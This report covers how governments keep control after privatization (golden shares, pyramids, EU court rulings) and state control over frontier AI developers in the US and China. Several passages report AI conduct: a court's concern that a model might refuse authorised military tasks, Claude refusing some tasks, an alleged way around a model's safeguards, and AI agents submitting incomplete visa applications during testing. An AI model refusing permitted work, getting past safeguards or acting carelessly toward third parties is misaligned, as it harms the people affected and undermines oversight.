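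That figure probably overstates how much power governments had, because a rule that a firm's head office must stay in the country counts as a golden share, just as a veto over any takeover does. The study also reports 65 firms with golden shares in both 1996 and 2000, which suggests that it did not remove firms whose golden shares had expired. Britain's golden shares in its regional electricity companies, for example, lapsed in March 1995, and several takeover bids followed within months.

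The finding about shareholdings is more secure. *Reluctant privatization* (Bortolotti and Faccio, 2006), an earlier version of the study, followed 40 of the 42 firms until the end of 2005. The government was still a major shareholder in 34 of them, with an average of 39 per cent of the votes.

Britain and other common law countries mostly relied on golden shares, while governments in continental Europe tended to keep large shareholdings. Legal tradition made no clear difference to the two kinds of control combined. Governments kept more control in countries with proportional elections, where more parties can veto a full sale. Public debt had no clear effect, which fits the earlier evidence that fiscal strain explains sales better than the end of control.

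More recent figures cover only shareholdings. OECD's *Ownership and Governance of State‑Owned Enterprises 2024* (2024) counts 2,037 listed companies in which public bodies owned more than 25 per cent at the end of 2023. These companies made up about 12 per cent of stock market value worldwide, 47 per cent in China and 2 per cent in OECD countries. The figure for OECD countries is far below Bortolotti and Faccio's result, but they counted firms rather than market value, included golden shares and studied only firms that had once belonged to a state.

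The OECD figures also include shares that public pension funds and sovereign wealth funds bought as investments, so they do not measure only the control that governments kept after a sale. Governments have also bought new stakes, and *Equity Stakes* (Sancho, 2026) notes that they did so in 2025 without an economic crisis to explain it. Still, the OECD's *Global public markets and corporate ownership* concludes that selling shares in a state company on the stock market has often left control unchanged.

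### The instruments

| Instrument | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Golden share | Certain decisions need the state's consent | National Grid, Britain: lifting a 15 per cent limit on any one shareholder |
| Voting cap | A shareholder's votes stop at a fixed level, however many shares it buys | Volkswagen until 2008: 20 per cent |
| Pyramid | The state controls a company that controls the firm | STMicroelectronics, a chipmaker |
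| Pension fund or development bank holding | A body under state influence votes the shares | Vale, a Brazilian mining company |
| Appointment right | The state names directors whatever its shareholding | Thomson-CSF, France: the state's director could veto any board decision |
| Licence | The firm may operate only on terms the state sets | British Telecom: a limit on price rises from 1984 |
| Foreign-ownership rule | Foreigners may own or vote only a limited share | Airlines licensed in the European Union (EU): EU states or nationals must own a majority |

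A golden share usually has a nominal value of about £1, but it gives the state a veto over certain company decisions. The veto comes from the company's articles, the rules that bind its shareholders and directors. The articles list the decisions that need the state's consent, and changing the list also needs its consent. The other shareholders therefore cannot remove the veto, even by a unanimous vote. Governments are still creating such shares, including one in US Steel, and Chinese state bodies hold "special management shares" in internet companies.

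A licence or a foreign-ownership law does not depend on the sale, because the government could impose the same terms on a firm it had never owned. It can often change those terms later without the shareholders' agreement.

### A majority of votes for a small stake

Suppose an energy company is worth €1,000 million. A holding company owns 51 per cent of it, a second holding company owns 51 per cent of the first, and the state owns 51 per cent of the second. Private investors own the rest at each level, and none of the companies has debts.

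The state's stake is worth 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 × €1,000 million, or about €133 million. The state is entitled to only 13 per cent of the energy company's profits, but it can choose the board at each level and so decides how 51 per cent of the energy company's votes are cast.

When the state's share of the votes exceeds its share of the profits, ministers face the same temptation that Russian insiders did. If they make the energy company sell power to a wholly state-owned railway for €10 million less than the market price, the railway gains €10 million, while the state's stake in the energy company loses only about €1.3 million and private shareholders bear the other €8.7 million.

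In 2000, the French and Italian states held shares in STMicroelectronics through a pyramid of companies. By Bortolotti and Faccio's method, the French state controlled 50 per cent of the votes and the Italian state 37 per cent. If rights to profit matched votes at every link in the pyramid, France had a claim on about 27 per cent of the profits and Italy on about 13 per cent.

The weakest-link method can exaggerate control. By this method, German public bodies had 50.7 per cent of the votes in the airline Lufthansa in 1996. But a company held 10.05 points of that, and although a bank half-owned by the state of Bavaria had 44.5 per cent of the company, a private bank had at least as much. Without those votes the total falls to 40.65 per cent, which would still have been enough to dominate most shareholder meetings.

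### How Brazil influenced Vale

Brazil sold control of Vale in 1997 but kept golden shares that let it veto changes to the company's name, head office and mining business. It also had less formal influence through the state development bank and the pension funds for employees of state companies, which together owned about 60 per cent of the holding company that controlled Vale.

During the financial crisis of 2008, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva criticised Vale for laying off workers and pressed it to build steel mills in Brazil. In 2011, under his successor, the main shareholders replaced its chief executive, Roger Agnelli. The government had a say in that appointment through the pension funds and the development bank, not through its golden shares.

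Vale absorbed its holding company in 2017, and the agreement between its main shareholders expired in 2020. In January 2024 Brazilian newspapers reported that Lula, president again, wanted a former finance minister to run Vale, but the former minister did not get the job. The government's golden shares were still in force, so it seems to have lost influence mainly because the ownership pyramid was gone.

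Minority stakes held by the state do not always hurt a firm. In *Leviathan as a Minority Shareholder*, Lazzarini and Musacchio (2011) studied 296 listed Brazilian companies from 1995 to 2003. Return on assets and investment rose after Brazil's development bank bought shares, though less in companies that belonged to pyramids. In a 2013 paper of the same title, Inoue, Lazzarini and Musacchio found that the extra investment came from firms that had good opportunities but were short of finance. The benefits shrank as Brazil's markets and legal institutions developed. The bank may have picked firms that were about to improve anyway, and buying shares to finance a company is different from keeping them to control it.

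### Expiry dates and waivers

A government gains little by giving up a veto, as the release condition implies. Some vetoes, such as those over the British electricity companies, expired on a set date. Ministers gave up others when a buyer appeared. Britain's golden share in the carmaker Jaguar was due to last until the end of 1990, but in October 1989 the government agreed to waive it, and Ford bought the company for about £1.6 billion.

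### The European golden share cases

Many golden shares had no expiry date, and in the EU removing them often took a court ruling. EU law protects the free movement of capital, so a member state may not deter investors in other member states from buying shares in its companies. The European Commission can challenge a golden share by writing to the government, and can take the case to the European Court of Justice if it is not satisfied with the reply.

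France gave itself a golden share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine by decree in 1993. Anyone who wanted more than a tenth, a fifth or a third of the shares or votes needed a minister's approval at each threshold. The minister could also block the sale of four important subsidiaries. The Commission took France to court in December 1999, after an exchange of letters failed to settle the matter.

France argued that it needed these powers to secure its oil supply in a crisis. In June 2002 the court accepted this aim as legitimate but ruled against the decree because it set no precise criteria for refusing approval. Investors could not know in advance what would be allowed, and the decree gave the minister more discretion than a supply crisis required. France repealed the decree that October, almost three years after the case reached the court.

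On the same day as the Elf ruling, the court upheld Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies. The Belgian minister could oppose certain company decisions, including the sale of pipelines, but only after the company had made them, within a short fixed period and for reasons connected with energy supply. The minister had to state those reasons, and the company could challenge them in court. A government could therefore keep a narrow, predictable veto for security reasons.

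Governments have more freedom to keep control over defence companies, because the EU treaties let members take measures they consider necessary to protect their essential security interests in arms production. France has kept its golden share in Thales, the former Thomson-CSF. Britain, now outside the EU, still has golden shares in BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce.

In 2003 the court also ruled against Britain's golden share in the airport company BAA, which supported a 15 per cent limit on any one shareholder's stake. Three years later a group led by the Spanish company Ferrovial bought BAA, a purchase the limit would have prevented.

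Governments sometimes kept some of the powers the court had criticised. A German law of 1960 capped any shareholder's votes in Volkswagen at 20 per cent, let the federal government and the state of Lower Saxony appoint directors, and required a majority of more than 80 per cent for major decisions. The court ruled against this combination in 2007. Germany repealed the cap and the appointment rights but kept the majority rule, and in 2013 the court accepted that this was enough. Lower Saxony owns only about 12 per cent of Volkswagen's capital but has 20 per cent of the votes, so it can still block major decisions.

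In 2012 Italy replaced its golden shares with a law that lets the government veto or set conditions on deals in strategic industries, even if the state never owned the firms. In July 2025 the bank UniCredit dropped its bid for a rival, Banco BPM, after the government attached conditions to it. The European Commission opened a case against Italy that November. The golden share rulings made control more predictable in some firms but did not stop governments from extending similar powers to many others.

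### Unfinished privatization or a cheap safeguard

Critics say that a government that keeps some control over a firm has not finished privatizing it, and that outside shareholders remain exposed to politics. *The Costs of Control-Enhancing Mechanisms* (Cenzi Venezze, 2013) summarises evidence that companies are worth less to minority shareholders when control is separated from the right to profits, and that large investors expect a discount on the shares. This discount shifts the expected cost to the government. If buyers expect a veto to cost them €50 million in a firm otherwise worth €1,000 million, they will pay €950 million and the treasury loses the difference. Shareholders lose only if the government uses its power more than they expected when they bought.

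In their earlier paper, Bortolotti and Faccio looked for such a discount by comparing each privatized firm's market-to-book ratio with that of a similar private company. This ratio is a firm's stock market value divided by the value of its equity in the accounts. Privatized firms were worth less than their peers in every year from 1996 to 2000, but those in which the state had kept more votes were not worth less than the others, and in most tests they were worth more. Golden shares had no significant effect. The published article omits these results.

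Bailouts might explain the higher values. Between 1996 and 2000, governments rescued 7 of the 49 firms in which the state was the largest shareholder (14.3 per cent) and 6 of the other 92 (6.5 per cent). With so few rescues, the difference could be due to chance. But if investors paid more because they expected the state to cover losses, state control benefited shareholders at the taxpayer's expense, and the high share prices are not evidence that the firms were well run.

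Defenders of residual control see it as a safeguard that does little harm and makes a sale politically possible. A minister can tell voters that no foreign rival will buy the electricity grid, and can then sell all the ordinary shares. Some evidence fits this argument. Britain used golden shares widely and sold almost all its votes in the same firms, and golden shares were most common in utilities, where a sale would have worried voters most. But nobody can observe which sales would have failed without a veto, and Oxera's *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2018) says that direct evidence on the effects of such rights is limited.

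The safeguard argument is strongest for a narrow veto with an expiry date, like the one in Jaguar, because investors know what they are buying and ministers can reassure voters without running the firm. It is weaker for a pyramid or a group of pension funds friendly to the government, because these give the state influence over ordinary business decisions. A government doesn't need that influence if it only wants to prevent foreign ownership of a strategic firm.

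## State control over frontier AI developers today

No public record shows the US government owning shares, as of early December 2026, in an American frontier AI developer, meaning a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The government has instead tried to influence these companies through its purchases, security rules and voluntary agreements. It went furthest in February 2026, when it cut off Anthropic for refusing to let the armed forces use its Claude models without restriction. Courts have since blocked most of that ban but left one part in force.

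### Talk of a stake in OpenAI

In June 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the government might become a shareholder in the industry. By early July, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also suggested that other leading AI companies put similar stakes into a government-run fund so that the public could share in their growth, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). No deal is known to have followed.

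Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. At that price, a 5 per cent stake would be worth $62.5 billion, about seven times what the government paid for its Intel shares. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, pointed to the conflict between owning a company and regulating it. For example, a safety rule that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost the government $6.25 billion.

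A foreign state has a financial interest in OpenAI. MGX, an investment fund backed by Abu Dhabi, took part in OpenAI's November funding round, according to VietnamPlus's *OpenAI huy động được 11 tỷ USD*.

### Terms the government has obtained elsewhere

Three deals from 2025 suggest what the government might ask of an AI developer. The government has announced no plan to give up any of the holdings it acquired in those deals.

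| Company | What the government received | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| US Steel, June 2025 | One golden share with no economic value | Veto over plant closures, moving jobs abroad and leaving Pittsburgh; one director |
| MP Materials, July 2025 | $400m of preferred shares, plus warrants; about 15% in all | Minimum price of $110 a kilogram for its main product for ten years |
| Intel, August 2025 | 433.3m shares at $20.47 each, about 9.9% | No director; votes with the board on most matters |

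The government paid the most for its Intel shares, but they gave it the least control. Every $10 change in Intel's share price changes the value of the holding by about $4.3 billion. The government can buy another 5 per cent of Intel at $20 a share if the company gives up majority ownership of its chip manufacturing business.

The US government paid nothing for its share in US Steel, which it received as a condition of approving the company's sale to Nippon Steel of Japan. The share has no expiry date. In September 2025 US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its mill in Granite City, Illinois, reportedly after the commerce secretary warned that Trump would use his veto.

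### Anthropic's share listing

Buying shares on the stock market would not give the government control of Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed to list its shares, and trading began on 19 November. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 per cent of the vote, and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another that elects four of the company's seven directors. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust. A government that wanted similar power would need the founders' agreement or a legal way to override them.

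The US government may still be able to influence a company informally. In late November the board of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after removing him. Mint reports that the board allegedly acted under intense White House lobbying. Trump then said he was open to a government stake in Nvidia but had not raised the idea with the company. If the lobbying account is right, the government influenced the choice of chief executive without owning any shares or having any right of appointment.

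### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened next.

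On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to national security.

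Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, allowing six months for the Defense Department and others to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws. Yet the next day Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo had justified the designation, emailed Anthropic saying the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

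The Defense Department had little power over Anthropic as a direct customer, because its agreement was worth up to about $100 million a year, roughly what Anthropic earned every half day in the third quarter of 2026. The threat to Anthropic's other customers mattered far more. According to unchallenged evidence in the California case, that threat could have cost Anthropic several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone.

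| Measure | Date | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the Defense Production Act | Threatened 24 February | Hegseth chose the designations instead |
| Ban across federal agencies | 27 February | Judge suspended it after 27 days and ruled against it in August |
| Ban on military contractors' dealings with Anthropic | 27 February | Judge suspended it after 27 days and struck it down in August |
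| Designation under a 2010 procurement measure | 3 March | Judge suspended it after 23 days and struck it down in August |
| Designation under a 2018 supply-chain law | 3 March | In force; appeals court upheld it in September |

A court suspended the broadest measures within a month, whereas the Supreme Court took almost two months to end Truman's 1952 seizure of the steel mills. The government had already retreated a little during the California case, when the Justice Department said that contractors could use Claude in work for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary.

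### Why two courts disagreed

Judge Rita Lin in California ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. She also found that the company did not meet the 2010 measure's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. Once the Defense Department has a Claude model, Anthropic cannot see what users ask it, alter it or shut it down. Her ruling lets the department choose another supplier.

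In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). These judges thought the department could reasonably fear that a future model would refuse authorised military tasks, because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude.

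Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The court relied instead on the company's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates. It also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

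The Washington court's reasoning is hard to limit to Anthropic because other developers also train their models to refuse some requests. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials warned in October that developers would avoid adding safeguards if any safeguard the department disliked could lead to a designation.

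But the ruling covers only the Defense Department's own use of Claude and contractors' work for the department. It also gives the department no power to change Claude. Anthropic can keep its restrictions if it is willing to lose that business.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

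The California order stops the FHFA, which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, from enforcing Trump's ban within the agency, but not when it acts as the two companies' conservator. Anthropic had not contested the government's argument that the court lacked power over the agency in that role. The FHFA could therefore still keep Claude out of both companies without breaching the order.

The government kept working with Anthropic throughout the dispute. In April the company briefed senior officials on Mythos, a new model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, before releasing it outside the company. News reports cited by Lin said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it. This makes it harder to believe that the department saw Anthropic as a likely saboteur, though an agency might accept some risk to get a tool it badly wanted.

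### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord with Trump. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported that month. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) notes that the commitments are voluntary, although Trump called them "morally binding". The accord itself therefore gives the government no legal means to punish a company that breaks it.

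On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, using his administration's new name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The Force has 120 days to make recommendations, or until about 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. Hegseth is a member and Michael a vice chair, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Two of the officials who led the action against Anthropic will therefore help advise on how to oversee the whole industry.

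At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The questions in the charter reportedly also include whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards.

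President Biden's 2023 reporting order under the Defense Production Act lasted less than fifteen months before Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A reporting duty written into a statute would be harder to remove, because Congress would have to repeal it.

Clayton has already told a company what to do without such a rule. During testing between May and August, Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website. Clayton said the government immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems. He wants companies to be held accountable for such incidents, but the Force has only been asked for recommendations. In Higgs's ranking of the tools that make emergency power last, the Force is closer to new personnel than to a new statute. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has criticised the Force for lacking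 authorisation from Congress.

On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to stop foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters from compromising American AI (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). The task force can use existing criminal law, but its stated purpose is to protect the technology, not to decide what developers may build.

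The midterm elections of 3 November have not yet changed any of these arrangements. Democrats won at least 54 Senate seats and 252 House seats, according to an early count in Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. From January they can investigate the administration's dealings with AI companies and withhold money from its programmes. To pass most laws, however, they will need 60 votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

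### China's controls

China's government has formal powers over AI companies that the American government lacks. The evidence is stronger for some of these powers than for others, and their existence does not show how officials use them.

| Form of control | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Special management share | A state-backed investor holds 1% of a main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance and appoints one of its three directors | Documented in company records |
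| Party organisation | Companies must provide the conditions for Communist Party branches to operate | Documented in company law |
| State funds | City government funds have invested in Zhipu, a Beijing AI developer | Documented in company announcements |
| Approval before release | Chatbots and similar public services that could influence opinion need a security assessment and registration | Documented in rules in force since August 2023 |
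| Limits on staff travel | DeepSeek has held some employees' passports | Reported by the press |

The special management share gives the state far more influence than 1 per cent of the votes would. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops the Doubao chatbot, says the arrangement does not affect its business outside China. The investor bought its stake in 2021, before the chatbot boom, and the subsidiary runs news and video services. The share is therefore good evidence of control over online content, but weaker evidence that officials direct ByteDance's AI research. The same is true of a similar stake that state investors took in an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023.

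The Chinese Communist Party's constitution calls for a party branch wherever at least three members work. In state-owned companies, the party organisation has a leading role in major decisions. In private companies, its formal task is to guide the company and see that it obeys the law. Outsiders rarely learn whether the party organisation has changed a private company's business decision.

State funds also give officials influence, but many belong to cities competing to attract the same companies. In March 2025 Zhipu announced an investment of more than 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) from funds including Hangzhou's. A city that wants an AI company to open a local office may have different aims from the ministries in Beijing. The national government set up its own AI investment fund in early 2025 with about 60 billion yuan.

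Approval before release is the most direct documented control, because it lets regulators keep a service from the Chinese public without owning any part of the company. The rules exempt research and products not offered to the public in China, so they do not give regulators a general veto over training new models.

The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports. Neither report cited a published rule, so it is unclear how many people the limits covered or whether they still apply.

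## Which forces would keep or end state control of AI developers

People who debate nationalizing AI developers mostly argue about whether the state should take control, and few discuss how it would give control back. No government has yet run a frontier AI developer and then released it, so any prediction about how control would end is an inference from other industries, which differ from AI in some large ways.

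### What each side assumes about an exit

Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that President Trump ruled out nationalizing the leading AI companies in a September interview, but said the US "might" buy stakes in them. A common forecast is that the US government will instead gradually add to its powers over the companies, which is called soft nationalization. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes three stages. The government first asks for reports and tests, then requires its approval for some training runs and releases, and finally directs part of the companies' work in secure facilities. The companies stay in private hands unless there is a crisis.

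Several of the resulting controls have already ended, although the forecast treats them as durable and contains little about how any of them would end. President Biden's reporting order lasted less than fifteen months, and courts blocked most of the ban on Anthropic. In mid-2026 the government temporarily made Anthropic restrict access to Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes both outright state ownership and small state stakes. He argues that bureaucracies preserve existing structures and that regulators come to protect the companies they supervise, which would make control hard to undo. His best example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which began regulating American air fares and routes in 1938. But Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter chose to run it, decided that only abolishing the board would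 help passengers, and it closed at the end of 1984. The case supports Thierer's view that such control can last for decades, but it also shows that a determined insider can help end it.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders propose that the state take over the two companies only if investors abandon them. The companies would become public laboratories, and local or regional utilities would run the computers. Schneier and Sanders describe no way back to private ownership because they expect the companies to be useful to the public but possibly never profitable. If the companies do become profitable, private buyers could return, as they did for the banks rescued in 2008.

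In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wants the state to take AI developers without paying their owners. He calls this a question of sovereignty, which leaves no obvious reason ever to return the companies. He suggests using the Defense Production Act, but its power to requisition property expired in 1953. The US Constitution also requires compensation when the government takes private property, so Ackerman's plan would face a court challenge even if Congress passed a new law.

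In Townhall, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, proposes a much lighter form of control, with no new agency or formal rule. Developers would promise the White House to use at least 75 per cent of their computing power to serve users, which would leave less for building more powerful models. This would be the easiest control to undo, since a company could stop complying.

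### New offices and contractors

An office that supervises AI developers would employ people whose careers depend on it, and its suppliers would want its budget to grow. In the closest historical case, employees, contractors and local members of Congress defended the US national laboratories.

Contractors are already gaining from military spending on AI. The Associated Press' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation* (2026) quotes a venture capital researcher who expected $13.5 billion of the defence budget to go to autonomous systems and AI. The founders and investors at the same event want the government to buy their products, but they welcomed its reluctance to regulate them.

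A laboratory contractor has no capital invested in the site and few other customers, so it loses little by accepting state control. By contrast, the annual value of Anthropic's agreement with the Defense Department was about half a day of the company's revenue. A large AI developer would therefore probably resist control that endangered its commercial sales, even if it wanted military contracts.

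Outside auditors are a more likely constituency. The September accord between Trump and the technology companies provides for them, and several bills would make audits compulsory. An audit firm would have reason to defend such a law, since it could lose most of its business if Congress repealed it. Evaluators who believe that audits prevent disasters would defend the law too, and legislators would find it hard to tell the two motives apart.

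### Secrecy

Secrecy helps preserve state control when outsiders cannot judge whether that control is still necessary. The closest case is the part of Britain's defence research agency that the state kept.

The dispute over Fable 5 had some of the same features. According to The Cairo Review, officials believed that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards, but they published no evidence. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions, and outsiders could not tell who was right. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary 30-day process in which the government can use classified benchmarks to test new models before release. If officials used the results to delay a model, the public might never learn how dangerous it was.

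But unlike a warhead factory, an AI developer sells to the public. Once a model is on sale, customers and independent researchers can test it and dispute the government's claims, so a government that wanted to keep its reasons secret would also have to keep the model off the market. Secrecy should therefore do more to prolong control over unreleased models and military versions than over ordinary products.

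### Income from stakes

A government that receives dividends from a company has an incentive to keep its stake, as the US Treasury did to keep collecting the profits of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The incentive may be stronger if households receive the money directly, because millions of voters would notice if the payments stopped.

*'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reports that Trump presented government stakes in AI companies as a way to enrich Americans. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a proposed Public Wealth Fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, while Anthropic stayed out. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own 50 per cent of the large AI companies.

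A small government stake in an AI developer would bring each household little money. Five per cent of OpenAI was worth $62.5 billion at its November valuation. If the company paid out 2 per cent of its value each year, the government would receive $1.25 billion, or a little under $10 for each of about 130 million American households. A 50 per cent stake would bring each household less than $100 a year. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could pay much more because they were mature companies and the state took nearly all their profits. A fast-growing developer that still needs capital may pay no dividend.

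A rising share price can also discourage a sale, although it encouraged one at Citigroup in 2010. Trump claims that the government has made about $60 billion on Intel, nearly seven times what it paid. He cited the gain when an interviewer asked about buying into AI companies, and did not announce a sale. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count from the Cato Institute, whose analyst Tad DeHaven says the administration acquired these stakes without approval from Congress. No law therefore sets out when it should sell them.

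Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposes adding Nvidia to the list because the company does not need help, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). His objection follows the reasoning used in 2008, when the government bought shares to rescue firms and could sell them once the firms recovered. When a company is already healthy, there is no recovery to mark the point at which the government would sell its stake.

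The government also has a claim on income from some of Nvidia's exports. Mint reports that a January 2026 rule gives the Treasury an estimated 15 to 20 per cent of the proceeds from certain AI chips sold to China. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that as of May none of the nearly 880,000 chips officials had approved for Chinese buyers had been shipped, and that Nvidia said it later halted shipments of its main approved chip. Congress is now considering a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China, which would cost the Treasury little current income.

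### Public fear of AI

Public fear can keep state control in place if voters would blame whoever removed it for the next accident. The closest case is atomic energy, which Congress made a government monopoly in 1946. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors but kept nuclear weapons under state control. Public fear and military need seem to have protected the controls on weapons better than those on reactors.

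Many Americans are afraid of AI. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* cites a September poll in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, and Thayer cites another in which 63 per cent believed it could destroy humanity. Voters in both parties are concerned, Democrats more than Republicans. In an exit poll reported by MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*, 65 per cent of Democrats and 39 per cent of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

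These polls are better evidence of support for rules than for state direction of companies. NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress* reports an October survey in which most voters thought neither the administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough. People who distrust the government's judgement may not want it to run a laboratory. Some would rather stop frontier development altogether, and the campaign group Irreplaceable is spending at least a million dollars to demand this.

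Congress could treat reactors separately from bombs, but the same AI model may help a student write an essay and a hacker attack a hospital. Controls on the dangerous use may therefore restrict the harmless one. If the controls made popular chatbots slower or more expensive, the public could turn against the controls, as it did against controls on meat in 1946.

### Would the capability stay with the state?

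The national laboratories lasted partly because their equipment and skills would have been expensive to rebuild. An AI developer's assets lose value much faster. Schneier and Sanders say that frontier models depreciate within months, as newer ones replace them. David Robinson, who recently left a senior safety job at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that the time between generations of models "is measured in weeks".

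Computer chips last longer but still become outdated within several years. Suppose the state takes over a data centre with $30 billion of chips that stay competitive for five years (both figures are invented). It would have to spend an average of $6 billion a year on replacements to keep the centre competitive, and more if rivals were expanding. A government that stopped paying would still own the building and the old chips, but it would lose the capability that justified the takeover.

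Researchers can leave even sooner. Schneier and Sanders would bring the highest salaries into line with civil service pay and let anyone dissatisfied go elsewhere. They compare the public AI laboratories they propose to the national laboratories, where most staff work for contractors. Hiring through contractors would let an AI laboratory pay more than a government department could, but the laboratory would still struggle to match a private company that offers shares.

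The Cairo Review argues that a nationalized laboratory in China could lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to state computers. Security rules might stop researchers from taking documents to a new employer, but the researchers would still take their experience. The argument assumes that researchers have somewhere else to work. If the government directed every large developer, those who left would have to move abroad, start a company or change fields.

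A takeover would thus give the state less lasting capability than it gained from a reactor or a weapons laboratory, but the state might still keep control. Indian governments kept state firms open long after most people had stopped needing their products, and employees of a declining AI laboratory would also have jobs and a budget to defend. The laboratory would be easier to close than Los Alamos, though, because the government could buy a better model from someone else.

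### Capital needs and federal budgets

Congress oversees a research and development budget of about $200 billion, according to Schneier and Sanders. Anthropic's share offering in November raised $81.3 billion, about two-fifths as much. The comparison is rough, because the research budget is annual and a company may spend the proceeds over several years. But the research budget also has to pay for weapons, medicine and space research. The government's $5 billion Genesis Mission is far smaller than either sum, and Thayer says several developers have committed $2.4 billion of computing to it.

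Buying the companies would cost far more. At recent valuations of $1.25 trillion for OpenAI and roughly $2 trillion for Anthropic, the two together would cost about as much as sixteen years of federal research. Their prices would be much lower in the crash that Schneier and Sanders have in mind, but private investors would then no longer want to finance them, so the state would have to supply the capital itself.

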